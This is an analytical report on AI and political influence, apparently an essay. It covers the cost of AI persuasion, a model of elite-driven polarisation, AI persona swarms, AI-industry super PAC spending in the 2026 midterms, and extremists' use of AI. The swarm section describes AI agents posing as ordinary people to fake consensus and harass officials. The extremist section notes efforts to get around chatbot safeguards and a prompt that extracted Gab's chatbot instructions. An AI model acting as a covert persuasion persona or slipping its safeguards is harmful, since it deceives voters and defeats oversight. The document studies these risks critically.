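Anyone with access to a capable model can ask it to use facts and evidence. Choosing the best of many replies also works without help from the model's owner, but it requires a large set of past conversations to learn from. Chen and colleagues estimate that each conversation with a paid survey participant costs $2.39. At that price, collecting 56,000 conversations would cost about $135,000, which a campaign with one rich donor could afford.

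Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model, but a closed model's developer decides which changes to allow. Only OpenAI could have given GPT-4o the post-training that added 3.5 points, and outsiders can't see which part of it caused the gain. OpenAI may not have intended the gain.

The owners of leading models have another advantage that does not depend on making the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Even if every campaign had equal access to the same model, its developer could favour one side by making the model refuse to help the other side or argue less well for it.

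Hadshar's point that people might reject a blatantly biased AI has some experimental support. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

Cheap persuasion could also help people who have little power now. A small charity could use a chatbot that argues as well as a professional fundraiser, and a local campaign could use one to answer thousands of voters' questions. If the chatbot's claims were accurate, voters might be better informed. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI would not have to be perfect to improve on it.

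### What a changed opinion costs

The cost of changing one person's mind is the cost of a conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. The conversation's cost includes the cost of finding someone willing to talk, which most persuasion experiments don't count because they pay their participants.

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat with their AI. This produced 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the AI added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. In their first experiment, the effect on support for the tuition policy had fallen from 13 points to about 5 after five weeks, so they assumed that 5% of conversations would produce a lasting change:

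$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per person persuaded

Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost of persuading one person to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaign advertising costs $100 per person persuaded. An unskippable YouTube advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer in an election season, and they assumed that it would persuade one viewer in 2,000.

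The comparison depends heavily on that last assumption. People in a survey pay closer attention to an advertisement than people waiting for a video to start, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in real life. Their median estimate was 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, for the advertisements, but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. The table shows how the comparison changes under different assumptions. The rows using 14% and the last row are additional calculations from the same costs.

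| Method | Cost per contact | Share persuaded | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7% | $7 |
| Chat through social media advertisements, full effect | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chat through social media advertisements, 14% of survey effect | $3.68 | 0.7% | $526 |
| Chat with someone already using the chatbot, full effect | $0.05 | 5% | $1 |

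Under the experts' middle estimate, advertising is much cheaper than chatbots, even if the chatbots keep their full effect. The calculation therefore doesn't show that AI is more cost-effective. Chen and colleagues also describe the people persuaded as "votes", but their experiments measured support for policies, and someone can change their mind about college tuition without changing their vote.

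Low participation limits chatbot persuasion campaigns more than cost does. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 on social media, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. This would cost roughly $4 million if prices stayed the same. A billionaire could easily afford that, but spending ten times as much would not make the other 99% want to talk to the chatbot.

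The last row of the table matters most for the concentration of power. A company with a popular chatbot has already paid to attract its users, so each political conversation costs it only the computing. The $1 estimate is optimistic, since someone who asks a quick question about an election may be harder to persuade than a participant in an experiment. But even if the effect were only 14% as large, the cost would be about $7. An outsider with a better model but no audience would struggle to match that cost.

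### Would it work in a real campaign?

All the large experiments used volunteers, most of them paid. In Lin's experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could stop after two turns but chose to continue for seven on average. But Chen's team found that paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through social media, so survey results probably overstate what a campaign could achieve.

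Participants may also just be saying what they think researchers want to hear. The Save the Children experiment is some evidence against this, because participants donated real money, though only from a £1 bonus. It is also hard to explain as politeness why some opinion changes lasted for months.

In the 2025 British experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, similar to the third that Lin's team found in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI gave no more of it to charity than the others did. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week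 before an election or repeat them, but it is not yet known whether repetition makes the effects last.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about what happens when rival messages compete. Participants normally heard from one persuader, whereas voters hear from several parties, the news and their families. Lin's chatbots could move people towards either candidate, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. They would not if one side had a much better model or could reach voters its opponents could not.

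### If opinion became cheap to change

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a wealthy group that could change opinions cheaply could gain from keeping the public evenly divided instead of getting everyone to agree with it.

In the model, an elite repeatedly chooses between two policies and needs the support of at least half the public. Circumstances change at random, and the policy the elite prefers changes with them. The elite can move public opinion at a cost that rises faster than the distance moved, so a 20-point shift costs more than twice as much as a 10-point shift. Opinions stay where the elite leaves them. The mathematics is the same whether the elite wants what is best for the country or only for itself.

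Suppose, for example, that 70% of the public supports a policy that the elite also wants this year, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Getting its way is worth 500 to the elite, and moving opinion costs the square of the number of percentage points moved.

If the elite does nothing now, it may have to bring support down from 70% to 50% next year, at a cost of 20² = 400. With an even chance of needing to, the expected cost is 200. It could instead reduce support to 63% now, for 7² = 49, and still get its policy. Next year's move would then cost 13² = 169 if it were needed:

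49 + (½ × 169) = 133.5

This is cheaper than waiting, so the elite pays to weaken support for a policy it currently favours. If persuasion cost ten times as much, changing sides next year would cost 4,000, more than the 500 it was worth, and the elite would not try to change public opinion.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in the model either leaves public opinion unchanged or moves it closer to an even split, where a small push can produce a majority for either policy. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this shift. Polarisation here means only an even division of opinion and does not require the two sides to hate each other.

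The result is less clear when two opposed elites take turns in power. A divided public is easy for whichever elite is in power to steer, so each has a reason to build a larger majority that the other would find hard to reverse. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. Better persuasion technology can either increase or reduce polarisation, depending on the cost of persuasion and on where public opinion starts.

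The model's assumption that opinions persist is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. If 85% of a change disappears within a year, paying now to make next year's change cheaper is a poor investment. An elite with constant access to the public, such as the owner of a widely used chatbot, could keep renewing the effect, but only by continuing to pay. The model is most useful as a warning that an owner may gain from keeping opinion evenly divided, which someone could miss by checking only whether the chatbot always favoured the same side.

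### Coordinated AI personas

A campaign that can't persuade people to open a chat with its AI could send the AI to places where they already talk. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as ordinary people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their style, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

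Older networks of fake accounts, or botnets, mostly repeated the same message, which made them fairly easy to detect. A swarm of AI personas could imitate a group of neighbours. One persona might discuss football in a local forum for months before complaining about a new housing law. Another might agree and tell a story about her rent, while a third might object at first and later agree. The swarm could try thousands of versions of the complaint and spread those that worked best.

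Swarms of AI personas rely on apparent agreement more than on argument. People reasonably take it as evidence when many others independently reach the same view, but a hundred personas run by one operator provide no more evidence than one. A swarm could also send a journalist or an election official abuse that seemed to come from hundreds of angry citizens, until the target withdrew from public life.

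Swarms would avoid much of the recruitment cost in Chen's calculation, although their operators would still have to create convincing accounts and keep platforms from removing them. Their public posts might persuade less than the conversations in the experiments, since written messages did worse than dialogue with the same models. Reaching people also doesn't guarantee influence. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that operation. AI could make a similar one cheaper and quicker to adapt, but it would still need an audience beyond the few who were already paying attention.

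Some components of a self-directing AI swarm are already in use. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to target the programs that collect training data for AI models, so that chatbots will later repeat its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. None of these cases amounts to a self-directing swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it.

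## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

The people who own and finance AI companies also try to influence politics with their money rather than with AI itself, by paying for election advertising. Two rival donor networks, both with money from the AI industry, put more than $100 million into the November 2026 US midterm elections. One wanted light regulation of AI and the other wanted stronger safeguards.

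### How a super PAC network works

Since court rulings in 2010, US political committees known as super PACs have been allowed to raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a group of linked organisations. Its main committee collects the largest donations and passes most of the money on. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

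The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors. According to the news site NOTUS, a non-profit of this kind can run advertisements about a named candidate's performance on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

With an affiliate for each party, the same donors can tell different voters opposite things. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while one in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Gober that did not explicitly mention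 AI. Its closest reference to AI was a statement that he supported investment in technology to "defeat China".

Some of the network's money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this violates disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

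### Who paid

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million of their own money in 2025. NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the main donors.

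Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later as a direct opponent. It has one super PAC for each party, a third that supports both, and a non-profit called Public First Action. By the summer the non-profit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

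Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made its first donation because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. The company stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Yet Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in a single quarter. It could have met the condition by using other donors' money, but outsiders can't check because it does not publish its donors' names. Anthropic's gifts may also have helped indirectly by paying for other work, which would have freed those donors' money for campaigns.

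Both networks accept some rules for AI, including protections for children online. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office says they differ most on whether a single federal standard should override state laws, but aren't complete opposites even on that. Leading the Future wants such a standard, while Public First opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them.

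### How much they raised and spent

Published totals for the two networks vary by tens of millions of dollars. In January, Leading the Future said that its groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The main committee's FEC filing shows receipts of $50.3 million for that period. Conway and Lonsdale's company had given another $750,000 directly to the affiliates, which brings the disclosed total to about $51 million. The rest may have gone to the non-profit or been pledges not yet paid. By April, the network said it had raised more than $140 million to date. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the main committee had raised $25 million in the first quarter.

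By October 14, 2026, the main committee had taken in $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, according to a summary of FEC records in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Of that spending, $47 million went to other committees, and the main committee reported no direct election spending. In the second quarter, for example, it sent $10 million to Think Big, which spent about $8 million on one primary in New York, so adding those two figures would count much of the same money twice.

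AI super PACs have together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan. The networks' overall totals add up to $117 million. Part of the difference is probably spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race, and part may be issue advertising.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
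|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light regulation under one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in force unless adequate federal ones replace them |
| Money raised | $76 million by the main committee up to October 14; the network claims over $140 million for all its groups | About $80 million by the non-profit |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
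| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit published soon after the election. Two races in Leading the Future's column, including Mississippi's Senate race, were still undecided then, so the group's final number could differ slightly.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary would in effect decide the election. Leading the Future made Bores its first major target and spent about $8 million against him.

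Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the groups that favoured AI safety, while the newsletter HR NEWS cites a total of $13.2 million based on FEC records. On any of these figures, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had 39.1% to Bores's 35% with 85% of the vote counted. Nadler and the governor supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Rogelberg notes that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores anyway.

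Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner, Lasher, did not oppose regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either side.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First also spent millions promoting him in response to the attacks, and candidates often become better known during a campaign, so his rise in support alone doesn't show whether the attacks helped him.

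### The South Carolina Senate race

Among the competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee in the same network, spent $4.8 million supporting her. NDTV Profit reports a lower figure of more than $4.1 million, but the higher one fits the records better. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC data, shows $2.51 million from Building the Future, and American Mission spent over $2 million.

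Graham got 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future joined the race in its final weeks, when the seat already looked to be in danger. The industry's money came because she was already weak, so her defeat is not evidence that it hurt her campaign. She also lost on a night when Democrats won in many places where they usually lose.

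### Musk and the crypto industry

NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending at over $445 million, nearly four times the two AI networks' combined $117 million. That total does not include any influence he has through X. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of his spending supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race.

Leading the Future followed the model of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, more than either AI network. Other very rich people also did badly, including the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who both lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

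These defeats show that a fortune can't reliably buy an election, even when it is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary campaign budget. They are weaker evidence of whether the spending moved any votes, since a candidate who loses by five points might have lost by seven without it.

### Why wins do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's, but it had backed many people who were likely to win anyway. Suppose, with invented odds, that a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. If its money makes no difference at all, it should still expect about 41 winners:

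(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.25) = 40.8

Leading the Future spent much of its general-election money in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. Their win rates therefore depend heavily on which races they chose.

Most of the money went into primaries, where its effect is harder to judge. A primary for a safe seat can decide who goes to Congress, and voters can't rely on party to choose between the candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a more effective way to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. Public First put more than $1.6 million into the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. She won narrowly, according to NDTV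 Profit. A modest effect might have mattered in a race that close, but there is no way to know what the result would have been without the money.

The national swing towards Democrats distorted the results even more. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* calculates how much of each group's outside spending supported a winner or opposed a loser. The share for WinSenate, a Democratic group, was 100% of $281.5 million in decided general-election races, compared with 3% of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which supports Republicans. Better advertising alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The share was 1% for America PAC, which Musk founded, and 22% for the crypto industry's Defend American Jobs.

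Across the country, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. This doesn't prove that money wins elections, because donors often prefer candidates who already look strong. A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, some with AI money and some without. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the money changed what politicians did after they won.

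### Access and silence

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that large donors shape what politicians do once in office. It counts over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked groups before the midterms. Saurav Ghosh, who works on campaign finance at the centre, told Scripps News that the spending would "absolutely" pay off in the new Congress. The candidates' first statements after the election give this prediction little support.

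McAdams was one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, but he called for federal guardrails on AI. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who benefited from nearly $600,000, stressed the need to preserve American innovation, which is closer to the network's position. He may have already held this view, and the network may have supported him because of it.

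Donors could still benefit from access to politicians who don't support them publicly. A bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto, so a group needs fewer allies to stop it than to pass it. A phone call that removes one clause from a draft may help a company more than a friendly speech. Such calls are hard to trace, and the new Congress had not yet voted on anything when these judgements were published.

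The spending could also benefit the industry by keeping other politicians quiet about AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs partly aim to send a signal to other politicians. Here the signal would be that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without consulting the industry can expect a well-funded opponent. Bores said that powerful people had decided to make an example of him. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The network has described its purpose as helping candidates who understand what is at stake in AI.

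The visible evidence suggests that the threat did not work well in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state senate seat after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and making AI money a campaign theme. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won US House seats with help from Public First. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than AI spending.

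But people who defy a threat are much easier to notice than those who give in. A legislator who decides not to write an AI bill leaves no vote or speech as evidence. Interviews with legislators and their staff, or a fall in the number of AI bills after the New York primary, might reveal such decisions. The examples of defiance show that speaking out was possible, but without more evidence we can't tell whether others stayed silent.

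### What voters said about AI

In an NBC News exit poll reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll said AI would harm society more than it would help.

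A survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal seems to contradict this. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. NBC asked how much one particular issue mattered, so a voter could call it a major factor while caring more about several others, whereas Cygnal compared AI with other issues. In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but they were not the most important issue, which fits both results.

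People can also oppose data centres without opposing AI. They may object to the noise, water use or effect on electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day. Opposition to the buildings themselves is clear from local votes, where the side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Mills.

### Did the spending backfire?

Critics of the industry think its money caused a backlash. Bores said the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Miller and colleagues quote him calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Some donors also seem to have had doubts. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

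There is good evidence that the spending embarrassed its donors and gave Bores a national profile, but it is much less clear that it turned voters across the country against the industry's candidates. People oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to the spending, and someone who saw an advertisement about a "MAGA warrior" would not have known that AI investors had paid for it unless a journalist or a rival campaign said so. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted mainly for their own party.

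Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centres "can't help you", and that politicians in both parties would have to be more critical of technology by 2028. His own network also backed losing candidates, including Bores and several Republicans. The results are better evidence that voters share Public First's concerns than that the group persuaded them.

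Leading the Future also claimed successes, and it plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to talk of defeat by pointing out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it would need a broad coalition. That threshold does make new federal rules easier to block, but it would normally also apply to the national standard that Leading the Future wants. Until Congress passes such a standard, states can keep writing their own laws.

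## How extremist movements use AI now

Extremist movements rarely have anything like the money that AI donors spent in 2026. A small movement may depend on a few volunteers to write, translate and design everything it publishes. Cheap AI tools can help with all three tasks, and movements with very different beliefs have tried them.

Discussions of the subject often merge the claims that extremists use AI, that AI makes their material more effective, and that AI causes more violence. There is plenty of evidence that they use it but much less that it has won them followers, and the known cases do not show that it has increased the number of attacks.

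### Translation, pictures and advice

Supporters of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that once ruled parts of Iraq and Syria, began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023. For *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke followed the group's online channels and found supporters using AI to translate texts and to make images, chants and news bulletins with synthetic voices. The group's official outlets also seem to use AI for pictures and translation, but the evidence comes partly from software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, which can be wrong.

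AI-generated propaganda is more widespread on the violent far right, according to *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), whose examples include images and videos supporting anti-immigration messages in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes research that monitored discussions of AI on Gab, 4chan and 8chan as early as spring 2023. The founder of The Base, a neo-Nazi group, has recommended an AI tool without the usual restrictions, while telling his followers not to use it for crime. But he has few followers on Gab and Telegram, and his posts there get little engagement, 404 Media reports.

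Nihilistic extremists value harm for its own sake more than any political programme. Many belong to the Com, a loose online network in which cybercriminals mix with groups that blackmail and abuse young people. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) found people in this network advertising AI tools for exposing victims' personal details and making sexual images of them. Neves also describes less sinister uses by "sovereign citizens", who reject the authority of governments and courts. They share prompts, split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and promote a chatbot that gives them dubious legal advice.

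Some people have asked chatbots for help with violence. In April 2025, Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna. They found ChatGPT conversations in which he fantasised about attacks and asked about explosives, but no imminent plot. A 16-year-old who carried out a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 had used AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto. Wells argues that AI gave attackers no ability they could not easily have got elsewhere in any of the publicly known cases.

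In November 2025, the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist media, published a 117-page report collecting examples of jihadists' use of AI. It draws on three years of findings about groups including the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, and about attacks by individuals. Swindle reports in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* that MEMRI also argues that nobody can predict the biggest dangers. The collection is good evidence of what jihadists are trying and what they hope to do, but it can't show how common AI use is among them, because that would also require counting the posts and plots that did not involve AI.

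In one count reported by Wells, only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025 contained AI-generated content. That figure covers one country and one platform, and AI images may get more attention than ordinary posts.

### The Islamic State's guidance

In August 2023, Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that advises Islamic State supporters on technology, published an article on how to use ChatGPT safely. The article offered basic privacy advice and did not discuss whether a believer should use the technology at all.

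After the Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one of the group's supporters circulated a news bulletin about it with an AI-generated presenter. Others asked whether they could justify using tools trained on the data of "disbelievers". Many jihadists also object to images of living beings, and supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos.

Islamic State Khorasan Province, which operates mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, was the first Islamic State branch to give its followers guidance on AI. In June 2025 an article in its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, called using AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The magazine soon withdrew that description as a mistake, and some researchers think other jihadist groups had ridiculed the claim. The rest of the article stayed online, and the next issue also had a feature on AI.

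Most of the magazine's advice was harmless, such as using a chatbot to translate the group's texts or to think of a religiously acceptable business, like selling modest clothing. Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine showed a shallow understanding of the technology. A detection tool rated one passage, which urged readers to adopt AI, as entirely AI-generated.

Neither issue discussed using AI to plan attacks, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the Islamic State usually approves new methods in its magazines after supporters have started using them. In the group's main chat server, supporters have discussed asking chatbots about explosives and cyberattacks. Broekaert and Clarke could not establish whether any of them had succeeded, and they saw more talk than technical skill. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda — and plan attacks*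 (2026), researcher Moustafa Ayad said that some supporters make memes and dance videos for TikTok, while others try to get past chatbots' safeguards to plan attacks.

By April 2026, some supporters of extremist movements were recommending open-weight models that run on a private computer, because no company could read their questions and report them. A company that hosts a chatbot can refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI is also adding a feature that directs users who show signs of radicalisation to support from people or a chatbot. These measures do not affect someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. Such a model is good enough for many simple tasks.

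### Gab's chatbots

Islamic State supporters mostly use general-purpose AI tools built by others. Gab, a social network popular with far-right extremists and people banned from larger platforms, set out to offer chatbots that reflect its own outlook.

Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, presents the site as a defender of free speech. Thalen reports in *‘Based AI’* that Torba tried several existing AI systems, found them all politically skewed, and called on fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race". An analysis in The Jerusalem Post quotes him describing the worldview he wanted to counter as "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic".

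Gab launched its chatbot platform in January 2024 and soon offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler. When WIRED prompted the default chatbot, Arya, to reveal its instructions, it produced a list of things it was to believe, including that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Chatbots can misreport their instructions, but this list matched how Gab's chatbots behaved. Arya called climate change a scam when asked, and at least two other characters denied that the Holocaust had happened.

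Torba did not deny the slant, but he told WIRED that the platform was "unbiased and uncensored" because it allowed various views, including ones that dispute mainstream accounts of controversial subjects. Gab also offered left-leaning characters, some of which condemned Torba when asked about him. He said the service was gaining 100,000 users a week. When asked for evidence, he replied that he was the chief executive and had given the number. Gab's whole social network had only about 100,000 active users in 2022, by one estimate.

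In July 2025, soon after Grok's antisemitic outburst, Gab gave its chatbot a much larger audience by letting people question it on X. Within weeks it had posted more than 56,000 replies, with over 9 million impressions, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*. The group, which campaigns against antisemitism, found Holocaust denial and claims of Jewish control among the replies. About a quarter of the chatbot's posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, though these were not necessarily all antisemitic. Users had tagged Gab's chatbot in about 92,000 posts, compared with 44 million for Grok over a longer period.

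X then banned the account, according to *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*, a post on the partisan blog Fandom Pulse that called the ban censorship. Torba said Gab had contacted X and that people could still use the chatbot on its own site. By November 2025, Arya was one of several chatbots made for right-wing users. A summary of the New York Times article *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (2025) describes them as designed to promote Christian nationalism.

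Torba called Arya's politics a "foundational feature", so visitors to Gab's own site can know about them, but many people who saw Arya's answers on X probably knew nothing about its maker. Gab could choose the views its chatbot expressed, but it depended on another company to reach a mass audience and lost that access within weeks.

### Why adoption has been slow

Analysts have warned since at least 2018 that terrorists would exploit AI. Wells, a security consultant, argued in September 2025 that terrorists had adopted it only slowly and experimentally. For example, the AI newsreaders of 2024 got a lot of attention but did not become a regular format. Most propagandists continued to make audio, videos and images in the usual ways.

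Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI much faster. Criminals use it to impersonate people in frauds, fake identity documents and produce sexual images of children, and some sell chatbots without safeguards to other criminals. He uses the comparison to test several explanations for terrorists' slowness. A lack of skill or money is unlikely to be the main reason, since many AI tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation is also an unconvincing explanation, because platforms would have to be catching AI propaganda while missing much other propaganda. Age and hierarchy may make organisations such as al-Qaeda slow to change, but long-established, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI.

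Ideology may explain part of the difference. Most criminals will use anything that makes money, whereas some jihadists have religious doubts about AI and some on the far right distrust technology companies. Wells also suggests that many groups see little benefit in changing methods that already work. A convincing fake voice can earn a fraudster money the same day, but a propagandist who makes twice as many videos may gain nothing if the same few thousand people watch them.

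Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view from the history of terrorism. They argue that groups usually fail at first and improve by trial and error, and that they prefer tools that are cheap, easy to hide and simple to use. They criticise accounts in which terrorists quickly master every new technology while governments lag behind. Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the threat. Analysts who worried about terrorists using virtual reality overlooked how such groups choose technology. Others dismissed drones because they imagined terrorists trying to copy expensive American aircraft, but the Islamic State adapted small commercial ones.

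Evidence from 2026 partly changes this picture. Neves says the "ad hoc" use Wells described appears to be giving way to more organised use. Jihadists have set up Telegram channels that teach readers about AI, and developers with experience of cybercrime are marketing AI tools directly to nihilistic groups. Because some people belong to both criminal and extremist circles, criminals' skills can spread to extremists who would have been slow to develop them.

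But Neves also finds that extremists are still well behind cybercriminals in using AI. In a case disclosed in February 2026, a small group of fairly unskilled hackers used commercial chatbots to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. None of the extremist cases Neves describes is comparable. The 2026 findings weaken the claim that extremists only dabble in AI, but they do not show that AI has transformed what extremists can do.

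### Is the material more effective?

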